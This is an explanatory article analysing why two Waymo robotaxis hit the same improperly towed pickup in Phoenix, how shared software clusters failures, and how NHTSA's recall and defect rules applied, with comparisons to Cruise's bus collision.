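In traffic, the planner has to rely on predictions of where other vehicles will be rather than where they are now. A car following another at 35 mph is always heading toward road that the vehicle in front still occupies. If the planner treated that road as blocked, the car could never follow another vehicle.

If the pickup was moving at 13 m/s and the southbound Waymo car was 10 m behind it, closing at 2.6 m/s, the car would have reached the pickup in 3.8 seconds. If the software expected the pickup to move along its own axis, it would have predicted that the pickup would be about 25 m to the left by then. If it expected the pickup to straighten, it would have predicted that the pickup would be back in the turn lane. In either case, the planner would have treated the lane as clear.

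A tenth of a second later the software would have measured the pickup again. The pickup had not moved left, but it still had the same heading, speed and overlap with the lane. A forecast from those measurements would have repeated the error from slightly further down the road. At ten forecasts a second, the rate of Cui and colleagues' tracker, the software could have made nearly forty wrong forecasts in a row while the gap closed.

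The software probably had the information it needed to correct the error. The models take in a vehicle's past positions, and the pickup's would have shown that it was going straight for as long as the robotaxi had been tracking it. But a network has to learn how much weight to give that history compared with the heading and the lanes, and in most traffic, a vehicle that has been going straight and now points left is about to go left.

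The software may also have assigned some probability to the path the pickup actually took. A planner that weighs the risk of each path might then have slowed the car a little or moved it to the right. Waymo has not published the probabilities or the level of risk at which its cars would have braked.

With either of the two most likely errors, the software would have predicted that the pickup would move out of the car's way in about a tenth of a second. The planner would therefore have found a conflict only when the car was about a tenth of a second from the pickup, with a gap of roughly a quarter of a metre. Even if the car had braked instantly at 8 m/s², it would have needed more than 0.4 m to slow to the pickup's speed.

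## Why did a second car hit the same truck two minutes later?

The eastbound Waymo car had the same software fault as the southbound one, and it encountered the same pickup at the same angle. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several units fail for the same reason. The tow truck had driven on after the first collision, and nothing on record shows that Waymo warned its other cars.

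In the recall report published by NHTSA, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 444 recalled driving systems had the defect. The recall covers all software versions before the 20 December 2023 release, so the two cars may have been running different versions, but both versions had the defect.

The differences between the collisions help rule out other causes. They happened on different streets, with the cars travelling in different directions at different speeds, so an error at one place on Waymo's map could not explain both. A misaligned sensor on one car could not explain both either, because a different car hit the pickup each time. But both streets had a centre turn lane beside the Waymo car's lane, so the comparison does not show whether that layout contributed to the wrong forecast.

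In *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving car safety, compares common-cause failures to hurricanes. A hurricane damages many houses in a town together, and a shared defect can make many cars fail together. One of his examples is a hardware flaw that is present in every car but triggered only by a rare circumstance. The Phoenix fault was much like this, but in software.

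The pickup endangered only Waymo cars that came up behind it in the lane it overlapped, but the tow truck kept pulling it from one street to the next. The tow truck stopped only after the second collision, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Recalls and Updates Robotaxi Software After Two Cars Crashed*. Waymo told TechCrunch that this collision damaged a sensor and the front left bumper, which is consistent with the eastbound car being the one that left on a tow truck.

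### What shared software does to the odds

Suppose two human drivers come up behind the pickup, each with a 10% chance of hitting it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both hit it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 in 100.

Suppose two cars run identical software, and there is a 10% chance that this software mispredicts how the pickup will move. If it fails in one car, it will also fail in the other, so the chance of two collisions is 10%. Once the first car has hit the pickup, a second collision is almost certain.

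| Outcome of two encounters | Independent drivers | Identical software |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 81% | 90% |
| One collision | 18% | 0% |
| Two collisions | 1% | 10% |
| Average number of collisions | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average is the same in both columns. Sharing software does not by itself add collisions, but it clusters them, so the second can happen before anyone has learned from the first. That mattered little in Phoenix, where both collisions were minor, but it would matter much more if hundreds of cars failed in the same hour.

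Real cases fall between the two columns. If each car has a chance p of a collision, and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then

P(both collide) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If each car has a 10% chance of hitting the pickup and the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.5, the chance that both hit it is 5.5%. Two cars with identical software can still differ in speed, lane position, and how early they detect the pickup. Human drivers are not fully independent either, since a badly lit or oddly placed vehicle is harder for all of them to judge.

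### How likely was a collision in each encounter?

The 10% is only an example. The record contains two known encounters between a Waymo car and this pickup, and both ended in a collision. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives p a probability density of 3p² after two collisions in two encounters. The mean is

∫₀¹ p · 3p² dp = 3/4

The estimate is therefore 0.75, with a 95% chance that p is above 0.37.

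Two collisions in two known encounters is weak evidence on its own, because outsiders learn of an encounter only if it ended in a collision. The known encounters would therefore all be collisions whatever the value of p. If three other Waymo cars passed the pickup safely, the mean would fall to 0.43, and if eight did, it would fall to 0.25.

The timing is better evidence that the chance of a collision was not tiny. If each Waymo car that met the tow truck had a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the pickup, two collisions would have taken an average of 200 encounters. One tow truck could hardly have met that many Waymo cars on a single trip, since the recall covered only 444 driving systems across all of Waymo's cities. Waymo could perhaps settle the question by searching its cars' logs for encounters with the tow truck, but it has not published a count.

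### Would different software have helped?

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm for many decisions "algorithmic monoculture". Most of their examples come from hiring and lending. A loan applicant rejected by one bank can try another, but that helps little if all the banks use the same model.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to make several models less likely to fail together. If k models learn from independent sets of data, and each has a chance q of being wrong about a particular case, the chance that all of them are wrong is qᵏ. With q = 0.1 and three models, that is 1 in 1,000. If all the cars in a fleet run copies of one model, the chance that they are all wrong stays close to q, however many cars there are.

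Training several models on the same data may not help much either. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by random choices during training, which a fresh run can sometimes avoid, from errors caused by the data. If a rare kind of case makes up a share r of all cases, a sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For something that occurs once in a million cases, a sample of a million has a 37% chance of containing no example. Reducing that chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4.6 million.

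Waymo has not disclosed what its training data contained, but it may not have included a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned. If so, the two cars could have made the same mistake even if their models had been trained separately.

Using systems from different companies might not have solved the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

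*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language models acting in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. That finding is not about driving, but Uber's researchers also built prediction software on the assumption that vehicles move roughly in the direction they point, so another company's car could plausibly have made the same error in Phoenix.

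Some shared errors only show that a problem is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and that the difficult questions are the ones many models get wrong. In Phoenix, human drivers are the obvious comparison. Some presumably passed the pickup that morning, and none of the published accounts mentions a human driver hitting it. That suggests the pickup was not especially hard to avoid, though a minor collision involving only human drivers might not have been publicly recorded.

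Variety also has a drawback if the alternatives are worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds that a mix of algorithms is informationally better than a single one, provided that the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. Suppose two cars with the same system had a 10% chance of both hitting the pickup and otherwise both missed it. If Waymo had given one car a different system with a 30% chance of hitting the pickup, and the two systems failed independently, the chance of two collisions would fall from 10% to 3%, but the average number of collisions would double, from 0.2 to 0.4.

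### One repair for every car

Waymo could also fix the fault in every car at once, and had done so about a month after the collisions. If thousands of human drivers misjudge vehicles towed at an angle, each of them has to learn separately, and most never will.

Aleksandar Bauranov writes in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that fixes "propagate at the speed of software". Waymo's update, however, repaired only its own cars. Bauranov also complains that the same kinds of robotaxi accident keep happening, and wants regulators to be able to make every company test for a failure that one of them has found.

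An update can spread a fault just as widely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a release that changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The release went out broadly in mid-September 2025, and the recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. A further update reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

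Until a fault is fixed, the same mistake can recur many times in a day. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. A month earlier in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones five times in one day, according to SelfDrivingCars360's report on the same recall.

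### Could Waymo have warned the other car?

Waymo ran both cars and could communicate with them, so it had a way to warn the second car after the first collision, unlike two human drivers who did not know each other. But it had only between one and three minutes to do so.

Waymo did not mention a warning in the crash reports, the recall report or the blog post, so the record does not show whether it tried to give one. Waymo mentioned the first collision in the eastbound crash report, but it wrote that report after the second collision, so this does not show that anyone at the company knew of the first before the second happened.

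#### Remote staff

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), published five months after the collisions, explains how a car can request help from a remote worker. The worker can watch live video from the car, rewind it, tell the car that a lane is closed, or suggest a path. The car can follow or reject the advice, and it keeps driving itself while it waits for a reply.

The car normally starts the exchange with remote staff, but it has no reason to do so when it has forecast a clear lane, as the eastbound car probably had. A worker would not have been watching it by chance either. Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously monitor cars. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

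Waymo's staff can get involved after a collision without the car asking them a question. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that it designed its collision alerts to reach operators in about a tenth of a second, and its cars to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an operator confirms it. A specialist team then deals with the police and any riders, and arranges towing. Waymo did not list warning nearby cars among that team's tasks, though it wrote that the list was incomplete.

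If the alerts worked the same way in December 2023, staff could have had more than a minute to act. But Waymo has not disclosed whether the alerts worked that way then, or whether the southbound car detected such a light impact. An operator would also have had to realise from one minor collision that the next Waymo car was likely to hit the same pickup. Operators would not have needed to work that out if Waymo had a standing rule to steer other cars away from any vehicle that drives off after a collision, but there is no public evidence that it had one.

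#### Shared road information

Four months before the collisions, Waymo (2023) wrote that its driving system could "learn from road events across the entire fleet". The passage describes learning from experience, not a live warning from one car to another.

Later examples are closer to a shared hazard warning. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the company began sending its whole fleet information about regional outages. CNET's *Street Smarts* (April 2026) describes a pilot programme in which Waymo tells local transport agencies and drivers who use the navigation app Waze about potholes its cars detect.

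A tow truck traveling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so a warning fixed to the place of the first collision would have been useless by the time of the second. The warning would have had to describe the tow truck and follow its movement. Even then, the eastbound car had presumably already detected the pickup, so the warning would also have had to override the car's forecast of the pickup's path, for example by making the car keep out of the lane beside the turn lane.

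#### Suspending service

Waymo has since shown that it can withdraw cars from an area. During the San Francisco power cut, it paused service there and directed its cars to pull over and park. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. The outage caused so many requests at once that staff fell behind, which made them a poor safeguard against that failure. Some cars waited in the street for a reply and added to the congestion.

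Koopman had given almost exactly this example in the 2024 essay. After the outage, Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Koopman and Missy Cummings, another robotaxi safety researcher, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

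Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on automated driving, noticed that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that such jams are hard to clear if a company treats each car "as independent rather than as part of a broader system". The same criticism would apply to Phoenix if Waymo handled the first collision as a problem for only that car.

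Waymo reacted faster in April 2026. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), one of its cars slowed but did not stop for deep water on a 40 mph road. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when all 3,791 affected vehicles could drive.

Even a same-day restriction would have come too late to protect the eastbound car in Phoenix. It could have protected other cars in the nine days before the software update began, if they had encountered the same tow truck or one like it. Waymo wrote in the blog post that the update had not interrupted its ride-hailing service, but did not mention whether it had restricted its cars in the meantime.

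## Why was a recall filed after the software had been replaced?

In the United States, a recall begins when a manufacturer tells NHTSA that a vehicle or a piece of equipment has a safety defect. The manufacturer must also repair the defect, but it can do that before telling the agency. Waymo had new software on all the affected cars by 12 January 2024. On 7 February, its Safety Board, a group of senior executives, decided that the old software still required a recall report, and Waymo filed one six days later.

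### From the collisions to the filing

Federal rules require a manufacturer to report the main events that led to its decision, so most of the dates are public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Two Waymo cars hit the pickup |
| 15 December | Waymo first discusses the collisions with NHTSA |
| 20 December | Waymo talks to NHTSA again and begins updating its cars |
| 12 January 2024 | Waymo finishes the update |
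| 17 January and 5 February | Further talks with NHTSA |
| 7 February | Another talk with NHTSA; the Safety Board decides to file |
| 13 February | Waymo files the recall report |
| 14 February | NHTSA acknowledges the report and asks for changes |
| 16 February | Date on the published version |

In the recall report NHTSA published, Waymo dated the Safety Board's decision "2/7/2023", ten months before the collisions, so the year must be a misprint for 2024. Reuters counted four meetings with NHTSA, but Waymo listed five.

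Waymo wrote that it "carefully considered points raised by NHTSA" but did not list them. By 17 January every affected car had new software, so the last three talks were presumably about whether Waymo should file a report. The Safety Board made its decision on the day of the last talk. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that NHTSA wanted a report.

The published form is dated 16 February, but Waymo first filed on Tuesday 13 February, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024). NHTSA told Waymo there to name the component involved and explain how the recalled systems differed from those it had not recalled. The 16 February form includes both details, so it is almost certainly the amended version. Shepardson and colleagues wrote that Waymo filed on Thursday 15 February, which may be the day NHTSA put the documents online.

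The difference matters because a manufacturer has five working days to report a defect after determining that it is related to safety, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). The period starts with that decision, not with the collisions or the repair, so counting from 7 February, it ended on 14 February. Waymo filed a day before the deadline, whereas a first filing on 16 February would have been two working days late.

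### Who decided at Waymo

Waymo wrote in the recall report that it had escalated the collisions to its Field Safety process. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this process, which deals with problems found after new software is on public roads. Employees, riders, suppliers and members of the public can report them. Engineers on call around the clock review the urgent ones and can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

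A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams then sends each problem to the right staff for analysis and decides whether Waymo needs to act. Problems that need senior management go to the Safety Board, a group of executives from safety, engineering and product.

Waymo may have changed some of these details by December 2023, but it was still using the same names in 2024. The chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with a series of committee meetings from 20 April 2026.

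Waymo could improve a forecast without concluding that the old software was legally defective, just as companies release many updates that are not recalls. Deciding on a recall required different evidence, because Waymo had to judge how much risk the old software had posed. Waymo wrote that its continued analysis of that risk confirmed the low severity of the collisions and the "exceptionally low likelihood" of meeting vehicles in this arrangement. Those findings are reasons against a recall, which makes it more likely that NHTSA's unpublished points influenced the outcome.

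### What did Waymo repair?

Waymo has not published what it changed in the software. It wrote in the blog post only that it had developed, "rigorously" tested and validated a fix. In the recall report, it called the fix an "expedited software update to mitigate the issue". "Mitigate" can mean reducing a problem without removing it, and outsiders cannot check whether the update removed the problem or only reduced it.

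The federal rule required little more explanation from Waymo. A manufacturer must describe the nature of the defect, its physical location if it has one, and the risk, but that paragraph of the rule does not mention the cause. The manufacturer must also describe its plan for remedying the defect, which Waymo did in one sentence.

Waymo could have tested the fix with the methods described in the 2020 paper. Its engineers can replay recorded drives in simulation with new software, stage situations on a closed course, or drive on public roads with a trained operator ready to take over. An obvious first test would have been to replay the recordings from the two Phoenix cars and check whether the new software forecast that the pickup would stay in the lane. These collisions would have been easier to simulate than most, because Waymo's simulations normally have to estimate how other drivers would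 have reacted to its car, and a tow truck driver is unlikely to react much to a car coming up from behind.

It would have been harder to show that the fix had not made other predictions worse. For example, if the new software was more likely to predict that a vehicle at an angle would go straight, it might have been slower to predict that an ordinary driver would cut in.

Waymo's procedure in 2020 required a "readiness determination" for every new software version, in which staff compared its likely performance with preset criteria. If Waymo still followed that procedure in December 2023, it approved the new release within nine days of the collisions. It has not disclosed the test results or explained why updating every car took another 23 days. A gradual release would fit the general approach described in the 2020 paper, which is to start new driverless operations on a small scale and expand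 them as the system performs well.

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a similar cycle in Waymo's later safety framework, in which information from monitoring after release is used in development. The Phoenix update is an example, but the published account covers only the beginning and end of the cycle.

### What the law counts as a safety defect

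Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a recall of this kind requires a defect that relates to motor vehicle safety, meaning that it creates an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. The Act defines a defect as including any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material". This definition is nearly circular, so courts and NHTSA have had to work out what "defect" covers.

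The Act covers equipment as well as whole vehicles, and defines equipment to include any system, part or component. In an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) interpreted this to include programs, code, data and later software updates. Waymo's recall accordingly names its fifth-generation ADS as the defective equipment, not the Jaguar I-Pace.

The recall covered the 444 systems with the old software that could drive without a human. Waymo could count them because it owned all the cars and knew which software each one had. It estimated that 100% of them had the defect because they all had the faulty software. The share can be much lower when the defect is a badly made part, because a manufacturer may recall a whole batch to catch a few bad pieces. The 100% estimate does not measure the chance of a collision.

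#### How many failures make a defect?

Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Leventhal (1975) held that a vehicle is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the failures came from gross and unforeseeable abuse. The case concerned about 200,000 pickups that General Motors fitted in the early 1960s with a type of wheel that sometimes broke, in many cases on trucks carrying heavy campers. The court rejected both General Motors' argument that only failures within its stated load limits counted and a lower court's ruling that the cause of the failures did not matter.

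A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, which depends partly on the failure rate and on how important the part is to safety. In sworn statements, owners reported 436 broken wheels out of 810,000, or about 1 in 1,900. A statistician projected 1,503, which would still have been fewer than 1 in 500. Leventhal accepted this as evidence of a significant number of failures, but sent the case back so that GM could try to prove gross abuse.

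Two years later, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (Wright, 1977) dealt with carburettors that could spill fuel and start a fire under the bonnet. Owners had reported at least 665 fires, but GM predicted no more than three further injuries. Wright held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonable when the defect was clearly dangerous.

NHTSA's 2016 bulletin adds that the number of failures matters mainly when nobody knows the cause. If the cause of a software hazard is known, the agency considers the software defective even if it has never failed in use. The bulletin is guidance and does not have the force of law.

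### Was the old software defective?

Waymo stressed that the situation was rare, the collisions were minor and the pickup was being towed improperly. Each point could be an argument against a recall.

The situation seems to have been rare. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, and in its recall report it linked only these two collisions, both with the same pickup, to the fault. But Waymo itself had traced the collisions to its software, so in NHTSA's view there was no need to count failures. The government had a harder task in the D.C. Circuit case *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), where it had only circumstantial evidence that the cars had failed.

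Low severity is a better argument, because it bears on whether the risk was unreasonable. NHTSA weighs a hazard's severity along with its likelihood, and gives less weight to rarity when the hazard is substantial, such as a fire or a stalled engine. Two light knocks are much less serious. However, they were light largely because the pickup was moving in the same direction as the cars. If the software had made the same error about a tow truck moving at 10 mph, a Waymo car travelling at 35 mph could have hit the pickup at a relative speed of 25 mph. That collision would have had 25 times the energy of one at 5 mph, since energy rises with the square of speed. Wright made a similar point about the carburettors, writing that good luck in past fires did not mean the luck would continue.

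The improper tow does little to support Waymo's case. It bears on who was to blame for the collisions, and Leventhal held that such fault does not determine what counts as a defect. If foreseeable misuse by a vehicle's owner is part of normal operation, then foreseeable mistakes by other road users presumably are too. Waymo's tests already allowed for such mistakes. The 2020 paper describes simulating thousands of situations in which Waymo's car has to brake or swerve immediately, including some caused by other road users. Ford and Toyota both warn tow operators about unsecured steering, which suggests that people in the towing trade could foresee a tow like this one, though an ADS developer might not have thought of it.

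In its blog post, Waymo called the tow improper before mentioning any error of its own, but it also wrote that its car had "incorrectly predicted" the pickup's motion. The tow can have been improper even if the software was defective. Because Waymo acknowledged its car's error, Quartz went too far when it complained that the company "placed some blame on the pickup truck rather than its own software".

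Waymo could have made the stronger argument that a bad forecast is not a defect. The software in Phoenix ran as its engineers had built it but made a bad forecast, as every driver sometimes does. Leventhal accepted that manufacturers need not build vehicles that "never fail". If every wrong forecast were a defect, almost any collision that an automated driving system caused could require a recall.

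A system can work as designed and still be unsafe in some conditions. Engineers distinguish this kind of hazard from a malfunction, and it is covered by ISO/PAS 21448, an industry standard discussed in Waymo's 2020 paper. The Safety Act can also apply to these hazards, because courts count a bad design as a defect. But the Act has no test for telling a bad design from an isolated mistake.

The second collision helps explain the recall, because it showed that the first was not a fluke and that the error could recur whenever a Waymo car met a vehicle towed in the same way. Waymo may have meant this when its Safety Board gave the "unique characteristics of these collisions" as the reason for filing, but the company did not explain the phrase.

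The old software was very probably defective under NHTSA's reading of the law, but it is less certain that the risk was unreasonable. No court considered either question, because Waymo filed the report. A manufacturer that considers a defect too minor to matter can petition NHTSA for an exemption from notifying owners and providing a remedy. Waymo mentioned no such petition and would have gained little from one, because it had already made the repair and had no owners to notify.

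### How voluntary was the recall?

Waymo called the recall "voluntary" in the blog post, which here means that NHTSA had not ordered it. A manufacturer can determine that its product has a safety defect, or NHTSA can make that finding and order a recall, going to court if the manufacturer refuses. But once a manufacturer has found a safety defect, it must report the defect or risk a civil penalty. Waymo wrote in the recall report that it was filing "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

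A voluntary recall can still follow pressure from NHTSA. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) describes a recall as voluntary even though Waymo announced it in response to a federal investigation. Waymo's chronology of the Phoenix case includes talks with NHTSA but no formal investigation. NHTSA can open one based on crash reports and video, as it did in May 2026 after crashes in Texas involving Avride, another robotaxi developer, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

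Waymo may have had more choice about filing than an ordinary carmaker. The federal reporting rules apply to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". Waymo owned and operated every affected car, so it could have argued that none of them had left its control. However, the cars were carrying passengers on public streets, and the danger to other road users was the same whoever owned them. Waymo did not raise the control argument in its report, and NHTSA treated the recall as one conducted under federal law.

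Manufacturers normally have to notify owners of a recall under a separate set of rules, 49 CFR Part 577. Waymo had never sold the cars or offered them for sale, so it wrote that it did not need to notify owners, dealers or distributors. NHTSA's summary still describes the software update as "free of charge", a standard phrase that means little when the manufacturer owns the cars.

### Repair first, report later

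Waymo has often filed a recall report only after releasing the corrected software. It dated its report for the next recall, over cars that could fail to avoid a pole, four days after its last repair (NHTSA, 2024). It filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) about six months after the new release. The school-bus recall followed the same order. The main exception is the recall over flooded roads, for which the final remedy was still in development, according to ItsRecalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (2026).

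| Recall | Driving systems | Report filed | Repair at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles | 444 | February 2024 | Complete since 12 January |
| Poles | 672 | June 2024 | Complete since 6 June |
| 25E-034 | 1,212 | May 2025 | New version released on 7 November 2024 |
| School buses | 3,067 | December 2025 | Complete since 17 November |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | May 2026 | Interim restrictions only |

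Repairing cars before a legal decision protects people sooner, but it creates a legal difficulty. NHTSA's test concerns future risk, and by 7 February 2024 none of the recalled cars still had the old software. The Safety Board therefore judged "the circumstances that existed prior to the resultant software update".

Wright's ruling gives that approach some support. GM had argued that it did not have to notify owners because most of the carburettor failures had already happened. Wright replied that accepting this argument would encourage manufacturers to delay. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the carburettors were still certain to cause fires, whereas Waymo had replaced its faulty software.

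When a company repairs a fault before reporting it, the public also learns of the fault later. Waymo filed its report 64 days after the Phoenix collisions. By then the fault no longer endangered anyone near a Waymo car, but another company whose software made the same error would have had to wait for Waymo's report before checking its own cars.

### Is "recall" the right word?

Waymo's recall only changed the software on cars it already had, though many people take a recall to mean that cars go back to a workshop for new parts. Hope (2024), in *Two Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Crashes Lead to Software Recall*, put the word "recall" in quotation marks. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Waymo had announced the recall "so it can update the software", but the update came before the recall.

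Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has objected for years to calling over-the-air (OTA) software updates recalls. When NHTSA listed an OTA update to Tesla's automatic windows as a recall, Musk called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate", according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls*. In a statement quoted by Teslarati, NHTSA answered that a defect poses the same risk however the manufacturer delivers the repair. Teslarati also points out that an update may fail to install or to fix the problem, so owners have reason to want a notice.

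Recalls by remote update are now common. Raviv (2025), in *Over-the-Air Recalls Carry Legal Risks for Auto Manufacturers*, counts 5 in 2020 and 24 in 2024. Those 24 covered about 6.8 million vehicles, nearly a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year. Raviv, a former chief counsel of NHTSA, writes that remote repairs probably reach a larger share of vehicles than dealer visits do. The manufacturer must still write to owners by first-class mail, even if every car already has the update.

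Raviv also suggests that manufacturers consider treating an update as a recall when it is unclear whether it counts as one, because regulators may later disagree with a decision not to file. That reasoning would have favoured filing in Waymo's case, since a report required no further repair or letters to owners, while not filing could have led to an investigation and a penalty.

Calling every repair an "update" would bring back the problem of vague notices to owners, though Musk has a point that the word "recall" can mislead. According to Leventhal's account of the Act's history, Congress took up defect notices in 1966 partly because some manufacturers had told owners only that their cars needed unspecified "improvements". A recall report has to identify a defect and describe its risk. NHTSA also reminded Waymo in its letter that a manufacturer may not sell equipment with a reported defect,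 or introduce it into interstate commerce, until it has fixed the defect.

Changes since then have mostly affected how NHTSA labels recalls and how manufacturers notify owners. The trade newsletter Dealership Guy's *Latest Tesla software update sees key change to recall reporting* (2024) reported that NHTSA had begun in December 2024 to distinguish remote updates from in-person repairs. In January 2025 the agency proposed that manufacturers notify owners electronically as well as by post, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Publishes Updated Proposed Rule on Manufacturer Recall Notifications* (2025). Neither change would remove manufacturers' duty to report a safety defect.

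Covington's review of federal policy in June 2026 covers several deregulatory measures but mentions no change to that duty. Among the bills then before Congress, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would direct NHTSA to study how to get more recalled vehicles repaired, and the SELF DRIVE Act would direct it to write safety rules specifically for automated vehicles.

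## Have other joined vehicles been mispredicted?

Less than nine months before the Phoenix collisions, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of a San Francisco city bus after wrongly predicting how the bus would move. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise recalled its software and described the error in more detail than Waymo later described its own. Robotaxis have since collided with trailers, ramps and lift gates, but public accounts rarely show whether a wrong prediction caused those collisions.

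### The Cruise bus collision

On 23 March 2023 the bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's software detected both sections at first. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and the rear would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the rear section.

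According to Cruise, the impact was at about 10 mph (Wessling, 2023, *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*). It is unclear whether that was the car's speed or the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. The car had moderate damage and no one was injured (Claims Journal, 2023).

A small delay in braking can matter a great deal. Suppose the car was following 10 m behind the bus, both were going 20 mph, and the bus began to slow at 2 m/s². If the car predicted that the bus would hold its speed, it would place the bus 1 m too far ahead after one second and 9 m too far ahead after three (½ × 2 × t²). If the car could brake at 6 m/s², it would just avoid the bus by starting to brake 2.5 seconds after the bus did, but if it started 2.9 seconds after, it would hit the bus at a relative speed of 10 mph. Cruise did not publish the real distances or braking rates.

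The car's measurements of the rear section were evidence against the software's forecast. The joint keeps the two sections a fixed distance apart, so on a straight road they have to move at nearly the same speed. If the rear was slowing, the front must have been slowing too. But the software predicted the rear's movement from the front's, even when only the rear was visible.

Cruise traced the fault to software released on 12 January 2023 and updated all its cars on 25 March, two days after the collision. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and Cruise estimated that all of them had the defect. Like Waymo, it repaired the software before deciding to file a report.

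NHTSA wrote in its acknowledgement letter that Cruise's software could mispredict articulated vehicles "such as buses and tractor trailers", though Cruise linked only one collision to the fault.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, called the problem "exceptionally rare". In a statement quoted by Wessling, he said that Cruise's cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision related to the problem. However, the fault had been in the software for only ten weeks, so earlier miles could not have exposed it. Cruise's simulations are better evidence, because engineers can repeat the situation with small changes. Vogt wrote that the simulations showed similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

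Although such crashes were rare, Vogt wrote in a blog post quoted by Claims Journal that Cruise did not expect its cars to hit the back of a city bus "under any conditions".

### How the two errors compare

The Cruise and Waymo cars apparently detected the vehicles they hit, but both companies' software mispredicted how one body moves when joined to another. The comparison is uneven because Cruise described its error step by step, while the direction of Waymo's error is an inference.

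| | Cruise in San Francisco | Waymo in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Joined bodies | Two sections of a bus | A pickup and a tow truck |
| Forecast | The rear section would keep moving forward | The pickup would probably move left, out of the lane |
| Actual motion | The rear section slowed down | The pickup went straight, still partly in the lane |
| Result | The car braked too late | The car apparently treated its lane as clear |

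Wessling reports that the Cruise car's software had recognised the bus as a vehicle that could bend. The car would probably have done better if the software had treated the rear section as a separate vehicle, because it could then have responded as it would to any car slowing down in front.

In Phoenix, the mistake may have been ignoring the connection between the pickup and the tow truck. If Waymo's software predicted that the pickup would move along its own axis, accounting for the tow truck could have corrected the prediction. But if it predicted that the pickup would swing back into line like an ordinary trailer, the error was closer to Cruise's, because the software would have applied a rule that works for most joined vehicles to a pair that didn't follow it.

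Cruise's recall report was public well before the Phoenix collisions, but a test for Cruise's exact fault would probably not have exposed Waymo's. That test would have needed a vehicle whose front section disappeared from view and whose rear section then slowed, and as far as anyone has reported, neither happened with the pickup.

Robotaxis can also mispredict ordinary vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, describes a fault involving vehicles edging out of driveways. At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a vehicle would continue into the robotaxi's lane when it actually stopped. The robotaxi could then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to avoid a collision.

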